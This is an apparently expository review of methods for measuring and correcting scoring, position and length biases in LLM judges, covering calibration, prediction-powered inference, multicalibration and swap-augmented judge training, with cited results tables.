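A judge that gives scores can favour particular numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures this bias by asking the model for a random integer on the scoring scale. An unbiased model would give each integer the same probability. Llama and Prometheus (a model trained for judging) favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral tended towards 1.

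The method averages the model's probabilities over ten wordings of the request and computes a correction for each score y:

B(y) = log(uniform probability) − log(observed probability)

The method then adds λB(y) to the logit of score y when the model judges a real text. Suppose that, when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, the model produces 4 with probability 0.40 and 1 with probability 0.05. The uniform probability is 0.20, so B(4) = log(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 and B(1) = log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of a 4 and quadruples the weight of a 1, before rescaling. This is the same division as in contextual calibration, except that the probabilities come from a request for a random number instead of the input "N/A".

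The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their corrected probabilities. Unlike a shift in a two-way choice, this correction can change which of two texts scores higher, because it adjusts the weight of every possible score.

One version of the method uses only the request for a random number, and another puts the judging instructions before it. Asato and colleagues tested both on five open judges and four tasks. The figures are Spearman correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the judges.

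| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

The random-number method did better on summaries and similarity, and contextual calibration did better on relatedness and helpfulness. However, one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accounts for nearly all of the difference on summaries, similarity and relatedness. On sentence similarity, its correlation was 7 without correction, 32 with contextual calibration, and 47 with random numbers and task instructions. Averaged over the other four judges, the two methods are about equal on summaries (43.0 each), similarity (77.3 and 77.6) and relatedness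 (67.8 each). Both still score 2 to 4 points higher than no correction.

Contextual calibration did better here than in the tests of pairwise judges, even though two of the tasks compare sentences. It also needed no human scores, whereas Asato and colleagues used some to choose λ. Their results were sensitive to that choice. When they allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation on summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4 for the version with task instructions.

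Neither method helped much when the models judged the helpfulness of chatbot answers, a task they did poorly even before correction. Most of them gave nearly every answer a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the most common human score was 4. The same models rarely produced a 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the weak results to the models' limited ability. The results also show that the number a model produces most often when asked for a random one can differ from the score it gives most often.

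### When the judge returns no probabilities

All of these methods need numbers that commercial services increasingly withhold. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what each service returns:

| Model | Token probabilities | Most likely tokens listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations | Up to 5 |
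| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | – |
| All Claude models | No | – |

Five tokens are usually enough for a choice between "A" and "B", but not for a ten-point scale.

One substitute for reading the output probabilities directly is to run the judge many times and count the verdicts. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 answers to each question. This multiplies the cost, and it fails when the judge is confident. If all 100 runs return "A", the estimated probability of "B" is zero, and it stays zero when divided by any prior.

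Another option is to have the judge state its confidence in words. Older models were overconfident and gave too many round numbers. Hsiao warned the judge about overconfidence and asked it to argue both sides first. On fact-checking tasks, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. On summaries, agreement between stated confidence and human ratings improved with each GPT generation, while the results from token probabilities fluctuated. Hsiao tested only judges of single answers, so it is unknown whether subtracting a judge's leaning from its stated confidence would remove position bias.

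The typed decision models from the first section do return a probability for every verdict, and all eight showed position bias, so they are natural candidates for these corrections.

### What reasoning does to the probabilities

When a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the explanation usually determines which verdict letter comes next, so that letter gets nearly all the probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured this as the standard deviation of the verdict distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. When judges chose between two answers on RewardBench, explaining first reduced the average standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 for GPT-4o and from 0.318 to 0.215 for Llama-3.1-8B. The distribution narrowed for every judge and format in that comparison.

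A correction has little effect when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on 490 pairs and found that most token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. When the judge gave "A" less than 20%, the average was 3%, but "A" won 31% of the time. Adding 0.62 logits, the size of the correction in the first worked example, would raise 3% to about 5% and change no verdict. When the judge stated a probability in words instead, the average error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities.

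A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict may still be biased. If the order of the answers influences which arguments it writes down, the bias is already in the explanation, and the probability of the final letter no longer reveals it. A developer could sample many explanations for each pair and count the verdicts, but this takes many times as much computation. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead estimates a reasoning judge's confidence from its internal states, which requires access to the model's files.

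Leaving out the explanation keeps the probabilities usable, but its effect on accuracy depends on the judge. With verdicts based on the full distribution, leaving it out raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.2% to 68.6%. On MT-Bench, the accuracy of the small judge Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, worse than guessing. It rose to 80.9% when the judge scored both answers in one prompt, still without an explanation.

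Newer comparisons also provide evidence against dropping the reasoning in general. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that consistency fell widely when judges gave only a verdict. On its harder questions, Qwen3-30B became 52% less stable, though DeepSeek-V3 remained stable. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that judges scored 84.5 on a multilingual test when they reasoned at length and 75.6 when they did not. A correction that adds one or two points would not make up for a loss of 8.9.

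### One correction for every pair

An average leaning can hide large leanings in opposite directions. Suppose a judge favours "A" by 1 logit when comparing computer programs and "B" by 1 logit when comparing essays. Over an even mixture of the two, the average leaning is zero, so PriDe would change nothing even though every verdict was biased.

A judge's real leanings vary with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had very different results on the Moon texts and the news summaries. Asato and colleagues found that the leaning changed considerably when they put the task instructions before the request for a random number, and also when they changed the range of the scale.

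Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated a prior on one subject area and applied it to others. It still reduced the imbalance between labels, but accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different. They recommend estimating the prior again whenever the material changes. A developer can also detect the problem from the swapped pairs used in a PriDe estimate, because each pair gives its own value for the leaning. If those values vary widely, the developer can fit a separate prior for each kind of task or have the model judge every pair in both orders, which cancels the leaning within each pair.

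Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* that PriDe and CalibraEval adjust surface probabilities without repairing the faulty reasoning behind them, and propose retraining the model instead. They also object that such methods require a lot of computation, which seems inconsistent with PriDe adding only about 5% to the number of calls when it swaps 5% of the pairs. Their first objection is stronger. A single threshold can reverse the judge's decision on a close pair, but it can't help when the order of the answers has made the judge confident and wrong.

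## What does a small set of human labels add?

A human label is a person's decision about which of two answers is better, or about whether a single answer is right. Human labels on the pairs a judge has compared can show whether the judge overrates long answers or the long answers are better, because the labels measure quality separately from the judge. The judge's verdicts alone cannot show this. Labels are expensive, so the number each method needs matters.

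### Is length misleading on this task?

Xu and colleagues used LLMBar's human labels to correct GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the dataset's 419 pairs. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from the judge's preference averaged over both orders, the difference in word count, and the difference in the number of Markdown marks. The table shows agreement with the labels on pairs they left out of the fit.

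| LLMBar subset | Judge alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor (adversarial) | 58% | 86% |
| Manual (adversarial) | 63% | 80% |
| Natural | 94% | 93% |

The regression learned to discount length on the adversarial subsets, where the worse answer is made to look attractive. The correction changed almost nothing on the natural pairs, which showed no length bias.

The gain on Neighbor is weaker evidence than it looks. The longer answer was better in only 13% of those pairs, so always picking the shorter answer, without consulting the judge, would be right about 87% of the time. The regression may have fitted the way the benchmark's designers built their pairs, which would not help with ordinary answers.

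Xu and colleagues corrected for length on SummEval's news summaries without using human labels, and this removed information about real quality from the judge's scores. A regression fitted to the human scores could have kept the part of the judge's length preference that people shared.

### Deciding whether to turn a correction on

Xu and colleagues also propose a trusted-anchor gate, which uses labels without estimating anything from them. The developer ranks the answers with and without the length correction and compares both rankings with a few trusted pairwise labels, the anchors. The developer keeps the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

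They tested the gate on 60 sets of texts and five judges, drawing the anchors 100 times for each set. The last column covers the sets where length was misleading. For comparison, the figure for those sets is 61% when the correction is always off and 85% when it is always on.

| Labels | Turned on where length was misleading | Wrongly turned on, out of 6,000 decisions | Top texts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
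| 5 | 22% | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 74% |

The gate almost never turned on a harmful correction, but even with 40 labels it left a useful one off 41% of the time. The zeros are also weaker evidence than 6,000 decisions would normally provide, because the decisions come from only 60 sets. Xu and colleagues calculate that the true share of sets with a wrong decision could be as high as 6%.

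Forty labels from a strong LLM judge cost about $0.14, ten times the $0.014 that GPT-4o-mini's comparisons cost for one set. A developer can reuse the decision for later sets of the same kind, so the labels add about 10% to the cost over 100 sets. GPT-5.1, which needs no correction, costs $0.28 per set.

With human labels, the savings take much longer to appear. If each label cost $1, the cheap judge would become cheaper than GPT-5.1 only after about 150 sets. But labels from a strong judge include that judge's own preferences. GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar and rewarded detail, so anchors taken from it could not show whether people would also have rewarded detail.

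### Correcting many groups of comparisons at once

The gate makes one decision for a whole task. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead uses labels to adjust the probability behind each verdict and correct for many biases at once. Its method, CallM, treats a bias as miscalibration within a group of comparisons.

A judge is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But errors in different groups of comparisons can cancel out. Suppose the judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred whether it is the longer or the shorter one, while people prefer it 60% of the time when it is longer and 80% when it is shorter. If the two groups are the same size, the judge is calibrated overall but off by 10 percentage points in each group.

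For a group g, the paper defines bias as

bias(g) = the largest value, over all confidence bands, of | average of (Y − f) |

where f is the judge's probability for the first answer, and Y is 1 if a person prefers that answer and 0 otherwise. Each average covers the comparisons in the group for which f falls within one band, such as 60% to 70%. Multicalibration, a framework that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires errors of this kind to stay below a small tolerance in every group at once.

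CallM uses the judge's stated probability and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, which a language model computes from their text. An algorithm searches these inputs for groups where the probabilities don't match the labels and adjusts the probabilities for those groups, so nobody has to list the biases in advance.

Some bias can remain, and the paper proves an upper limit on it with three parts. The first is the tolerance. The second is the part of the judge's error that the numerical summary misses, multiplied by the part of group membership that the summary also misses. The third is the error in the algorithm's best approximation of the group, multiplied by the systematic error still visible in the summary.

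The second and third parts are each a product of two factors, so each part is small if either of its factors is small. For example, the summary may not show which company's model wrote an answer, but if the judge's favouritism follows a visible writing style, the algorithm can still correct it through the style.

A developer who already suspects a bias can specify it by adding an input column that records, for example, whether the first answer is longer. The second and third parts then disappear for that group, and only the tolerance remains.

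The paper tests CallM on five benchmarks with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The position error below, in percent, is the largest accumulated gap between probabilities and labels in any position group, so lower is better. The accuracy figures are for the version without named biases.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Position error, biases not named | Position error, biases named | Accuracy |
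|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 69% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 81% |

When no biases were named, CallM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favouring the judge's own model family. The largest reductions from methods that don't use human labels, including CalibraEval and a length correction like AlpacaEval's, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Part of CallM's advantage therefore comes from the labels, but it also did better than methods that use labels to fit a single correction for all comparisons. Naming the biases reduced the remaining length error by about a third on average and the family error only slightly.

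Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Correcting probabilities can improve accuracy because it reverses some verdicts. If CallM raises the first answer's probability from 45% to 60%, and 60% is right, the verdict switches to the first answer and its chance of being correct rises from 40% to 60%.

These results required far more labels than the gate. The paper uses five-fold cross-validation, which leaves about four fifths of each benchmark for fitting, or roughly 59,000 labels for PKU and 570 for MT-Bench. With 570 labels, the position error was still large, and CallM was only as accurate as the best rival. CallM also reproduces any undue preference the human voters have for length.

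### Ranking models with many LLM verdicts and few human votes

A leaderboard needs only one score for each model, so fewer labels may be enough. DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses LLM verdicts to reduce the number of quantities that human votes have to determine. After removing each judge's order effect, it combines the judges' scores into a consensus score μ for each model. In its simplest version, it then assumes that human scores are proportional to the consensus:

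human score of model i = c · μᵢ

With N models, human votes alone would have to determine N − 1 differences in strength. With the consensus, they determine only c.

Cai and colleagues work out when this helps. With n human votes, and if the consensus is known exactly, the expected extra error in predicting human preferences is approximately

human votes alone: (N − 1) / 2n

consensus scaled by human votes: 1 / 2n + Δ

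Δ is the error from real differences between human preferences and the consensus, and more votes do not reduce it. For 20 models, the consensus gives the smaller error when n × Δ is below 9, where n is the number of votes. If Δ is 0.01, that means fewer than 900 votes.

This simple version works poorly if the judges share a bias, because changing c stretches or compresses the scores but cannot reorder the models. The only exception is a negative c, which reverses the whole ranking. If all the judges preferred longer answers, that preference would still affect the ranking however many people voted.

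DIAL's adaptive version lets human votes change the consensus too. It chooses the scores that minimise

human loss + λ · LLM loss

where each loss measures how badly the scores predict that group's verdicts. If λ is zero, only the human votes count, and if it is very large, the LLM verdicts alone determine the consensus. DIAL picks the λ that it estimates would best predict a human vote left out of the fit.

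Cai and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena votes about 20 models, with verdicts from 21 LLM judges. With fewer than 800 human votes, ranking the models from those votes alone sometimes failed, as happens when a model wins all its comparisons and its estimated strength becomes infinite. Results from both versions of DIAL agreed well with a separate set of human votes even with this few votes.

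When Cai and colleagues used only 2,000 LLM verdicts, the simple version of DIAL hardly improved as they added human votes, while the adaptive version kept improving. With at least 800 human votes, the benefit over using human votes alone was modest. In that range, a rival method, AtC, improved Kendall's tau (a measure of rank agreement from −1 to 1) by 0.017 to 0.056, and adaptive DIAL stayed within 0.013 of AtC.

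### Correcting a win rate

A developer who needs only a win rate can correct that rate without correcting individual verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge compares models A and B. Let q₁ be the probability that it picks A when people prefer A, and q₀ the probability that it picks B when people prefer B. If A's true win rate is θ, the judge reports

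p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge picks A in 90% of the comparisons where people prefer A (q₁ = 0.9) and picks B in 70% of those where people prefer B (q₀ = 0.7). If people prefer A half the time, the judge reports 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. It needs estimates of q₁ and q₀, which come from human labels on a sample of comparisons. Dividing by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.6 here, magnifies errors in the reported rate and in these estimates. The errors grow much larger when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

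Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this division. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled comparisons and subtracts it from the judge's win rate on the others:

θ = judge's rate on unlabelled pairs − (judge's rate − human rate on labelled pairs)

Suppose the judge prefers A in 60% of the unlabelled comparisons. On 200 comparisons with human labels, the judge picks A 118 times (59%) and people pick A 98 times (49%). The judge is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate of how often people would prefer A is 60 − 10 = 50%.

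A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the judge a weight λ, different from the λ in DIAL:

θ = human rate + λ · (judge's rate on unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. For this judge it is about 0.6, which gives 49 + 0.6 × 1 = 49.6%.

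Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive how precise each method is. For the judge in this example, a true win rate of 50%, 200 labels and an unlimited supply of LLM verdicts, their formulas give these 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 18 points |
| Human labels alone | 14 points |
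| Prediction-powered inference | 12 points |
| PPI++ | 11 points |

The error-rate correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is as precise as about 320 human labels without the judge, so the developer needs about 120 fewer labels with it.

Lee and colleagues give a condition under which their correction beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate in both directions and the true rate is 50%, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

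They also say that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to less than 10 points when q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. That figure is for a reported win rate of 30%, which at these error rates means a true win rate of zero. For two closely matched models, the same number of labels gives an interval 18 points wide, as shown in the table.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They had 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models and used 10% of them, or 41 to 49 votes, as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The usual formula for a poll gives a width of about 24 to 26 points for that many human votes alone, so these weak judges added no visible precision.

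*Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes the error rates in a statistical test that limits the risk of a false positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses them in computing the estimate, whereas Lee and colleagues use them to correct a finished figure.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

The error-rate correction lets a developer measure q₁ and q₀ once and reuse them for new models. This requires the judge's chance of error to depend only on the correct verdict. A judge with a length bias violates this assumption, because it is more lenient towards a model that writes long answers.

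Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge can mark one model's answers much less reliably than another's. Mistral Large marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Fiedler summarises the judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect marking. In biology, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

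The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Error-rate correction, shared labels | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

Gemma was better at biology, but the judge's raw verdicts favoured Qwen. The correction with shared labels made the error worse because it divided the raw gap of −12.7 by a single J, Qwen's 0.382, which gives about −33. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong conclusion.

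Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ favoured the right model but overstated its lead, and the true value fell just below its interval of +5.9 to +23.7.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing labels. This check can miss a problem. In the mathematics results, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still showed a clear advantage for Qwen when the models were almost equal. The check also needs labels for each model, which removes much of the labeling saved by sharing.

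Prediction-powered inference has a different problem with reused labels, as Lee and colleagues point out. The judge's average error changes with the true win rate even when q₁ and q₀ stay the same. The judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 has an average error of zero when the true win rate is 75%. A developer who measured the error at that win rate and then tested a model with a true win rate of 50% would subtract nothing and report 60%. The error-rate correction would give the right answer here. Fiedler proves that changing PPI++ so that it can reuse labels from a model with a different win rate turns it into the error-rate correction, including the division by J.

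## Does training a judge on swapped answers remove position bias?

A developer who can change a judge's weights can try to remove its bias instead of correcting its verdicts afterwards. For position bias, the best-known method is to train the judge on each pair of answers in both orders. This usually makes the judge less sensitive to order, but it still changes many verdicts when the answers swap places.

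### How swap augmentation works

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, call the method swap augmentation. They collected 105,000 tasks, paired answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score both answers in each pair and explain its scores. They then trained Vicuna models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to produce the same scores and explanations. For swap augmentation, they added copies of training examples with the two answers and their scores swapped. If GPT-4 gave the first answer 9 and the second 6, the copy lists the second answer first, with scores of 6 and 9.

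Suppose the first answer has the higher score in 55% of the original examples. A judge can then reduce its training error by leaning towards the first answer. Once every pair appears in both orders, each position wins equally often and a lean no longer helps. It also has a cost. Let d be the judge's lead for the better answer, in logits, and κ its position term. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right verdict, here added up over the two orders:

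loss = −log σ(d + κ) − log σ(d − κ)

For any value of d, the loss is smallest when the position term κ is zero. With d = 1, the loss is 0.63 when κ = 0 and 0.82 when κ = 1. With d = 4, where the judge is already confident, the losses are 0.04 and 0.06, so training on such pairs does little to remove position bias.

Swapping also changes what the judge learns from a biased teacher. If GPT-4 scored an answer too highly because it came first, the original example teaches the judge to favour the first position, and the swapped copy teaches it to favour the second. The score is still wrong, but the two examples together no longer favour one position. This may partly explain why the largest JudgeLM judge, trained with all of Zhu and colleagues' methods, gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.

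To measure the effect of swapping alone, Zhu and colleagues trained the 7B judge on 3,500 examples with and without it:

| Training data | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Verdict shifts towards first answer | Verdict shifts towards second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| With swapping | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |

After swap augmentation, one verdict in five still depended on the order of the answers, and most of those favoured the first answer. Other changes helped about as much. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping gave 78.3% consistency and a larger gain in agreement. Supplying a reference answer in both training and testing raised consistency to 81.2%, probably because fewer comparisons were close.

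### A second test with a different result

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge on 268,000 examples of human preference data and 8,504 pairs of their own. They normally included every pair in both orders, but also trained a version without the swapped copies to test their effect.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, no swapping | Accuracy, swapping | Same answer in both orders, no swapping | Same answer in both orders, swapping |
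|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 76.4% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| HHH-Alignment | 88.5% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 80.5% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

Park and colleagues concluded that training on swapped answers did not significantly improve consistency but did improve accuracy. The drop on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, was about seven of its 221 pairs.

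The simplest explanation for the difference from JudgeLM is that Park and colleagues' judge had less room to improve. Zhu and colleagues' judge started at 73% consistency after training on 3,500 examples. Park and colleagues' judge had trained on nearly 80 times as many and was at least 88% consistent without swapping. JudgeLM's larger runs partly support this explanation. With 100,000 examples, using all of Zhu and colleagues' methods raised the 7B judge's consistency from 82.6% to 83.6%. But the 33B judge, which had less room to improve, rose from 87.9% to 91.4%. Two of the methods involve reference answers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of swapping.

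The two studies also measured consistency differently. JudgeLM could declare a tie by giving both answers the same score, and a change from a win to a tie counted as inconsistent. Park and colleagues' judge had to choose one of the two answers.

A consistent judge can also be wrong in both orders. Swapping raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 71% to 77% and reduced the share judged wrongly in both from 18% to 15%, as calculated from the LLMBar figures. The swapped copies therefore seem to have improved the judge's ability to identify the better answer as well as its consistency, perhaps simply by giving it more training data.

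### Rewarding agreement between the two orders

Swap augmentation treats the two orders of a pair as separate examples, so training never compares the judge's two verdicts. This matters most in reinforcement learning, which *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes as the dominant way to train judges. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

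Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, while another is right 70% of the time in both. If each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, both judges average 1.4 per pair. If a judge earns a reward of 1 only when both verdicts on a pair are right, verdicts that disagree earn nothing, and the steadier judge does better, averaging 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 against 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

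In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of reward on Llama-3.1-8B, using 22,000 synthetic training pairs. The table gives results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers.

| Training | Right, average of the two orders | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
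| Each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, rewarded only if both are right | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders did not affect how often its verdict changed with the order. The stricter reward reduced these changes by 8 percentage points, but more than a quarter of verdicts still depended on order. It did not improve the judge's accuracy in a single order. About 5 of those 8 points were pairs that the judge now got right in both orders, and about 3 were pairs that it now got wrong in both.

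On JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, training on swapped data reduced the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the stricter reward reduced it to 26.0%. Even with the stricter reward, the judge was about 12 points more accurate in one order than in the other.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each answer separately, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect this judge's scores, but it can give both answers the same score. On PPE Correctness, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied 9.4%. Counting each tie as half right gives 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judges.

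In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) link the two orders in another way. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output's score with its group's average. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its sampled verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other. Every verdict's score then equals the average for its order, so ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. Xu, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 verdicts in each order and also compare each score with the average of all 32. The 16 wrong verdicts fall below that average, so training makes them less likely.

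They started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and trained it on about 10,000 pairs. Their second test set, ReasoningJudgeBench, has 1,483 pairs.

| Training | JudgeBench, same answer in both orders | JudgeBench, right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench, same answer in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 49.1% | 68.6% | 37.7% |
| Each pair once, "A" and "B" right equally often | 73.4% | 52.0% | 75.5% | 41.3% |
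| Both orders as separate examples | 76.0% | 51.1% | 71.6% | 38.8% |
| The same, with twice the training time | 77.7% | 51.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| Linked orders | 81.1% | 56.9% | 80.5% | 45.0% |

When training time was equal, showing each pair in both orders did better than balancing the labels on one benchmark, but worse on the other. Much of the benefit of swapping may come from making "A" and "B" the correct answer equally often, which a developer can do without duplicating any pairs. Linking the two orders in a joint comparison gave the best results on both benchmarks, but only when combined with the ordinary comparison within each order. The judge hardly improved when trained on the joint comparison alone.

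As in J1, most of the gain is in consistency. The JudgeBench figures imply that the judge's accuracy, averaged over the two orders, rose only from about 65% to 66%. Greater consistency mainly helps developers who always show one model's answers first or who count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie.

Position bias persists in newer judges too. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that most specialised judges have it. CompassJudger2-7B, which had both supervised training and reinforcement learning, kept its verdict when the answers were swapped on 72% to 94% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) says that testing trained judges in both orders is still standard practice.

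In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested JudgeLM-7B on pairs of answers it judged correctly when the better answer came first. When they moved that answer to second place, 31.5% of the verdicts became wrong. For two much larger general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 9.6% and 7.9%.

### Training pairs against other biases

Swapping two answers doesn't change their length or style, so swap augmentation can't correct a judge's preference for a certain length or style. Correcting that preference requires training pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge overvalues. Park and colleagues made such pairs in two ways.

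For 3,062 off-topic pairs, GPT-4 rewrote an instruction into a similar one that asked for something different. The good answer was a plain response to the original instruction, from GPT-3.5 or an existing data set, and the bad answer was GPT-4's more polished response to the altered one. For 5,442 erroneous pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a convincing answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. One example describes the kookaburra correctly except that it calls the bird native to Korea. Park and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy if both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on the ordinary data chose the good answer.

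Adding these pairs raised accuracy on EvalBiasBench, their own set of 80 misleading pairs, from 66% to 85%. It also raised average consistency across the three benchmarks in the earlier table from 79.5% to 89.0%. Both versions of the judge had trained on swapped copies, so better training pairs improved consistency far more than swapping did. Part of the gain may be specific to the tests. Accuracy rose from 73% to 92% on a subset of LLMBar built by nearly the same method as the off-topic pairs.

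Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counter-examples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using theirs only alongside other data. GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers in their collection, so a judge trained on it could learn to mark down GPT-4's style. Park and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the improvement.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues extended the approach to 12 biases, including length, formatting, position, claims about majority opinion, and mentions of the writer's gender or race. They had GPT-4o write worse answers that displayed the feature being tested, and a second check confirmed that these answers were still worse. For biases such as position, they changed only the presentation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B briefly on GPT-4o's reasoning about the resulting answer pairs, then used GRPO with a reward for the right verdict. Their main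 measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after they add a bias, averaged over the 12 types.

| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Correct verdicts that become wrong | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.9% | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| Same training, ordinary pairs only | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary and OffsetBias pairs | 20.5% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
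| Ordinary and bias-specific pairs | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

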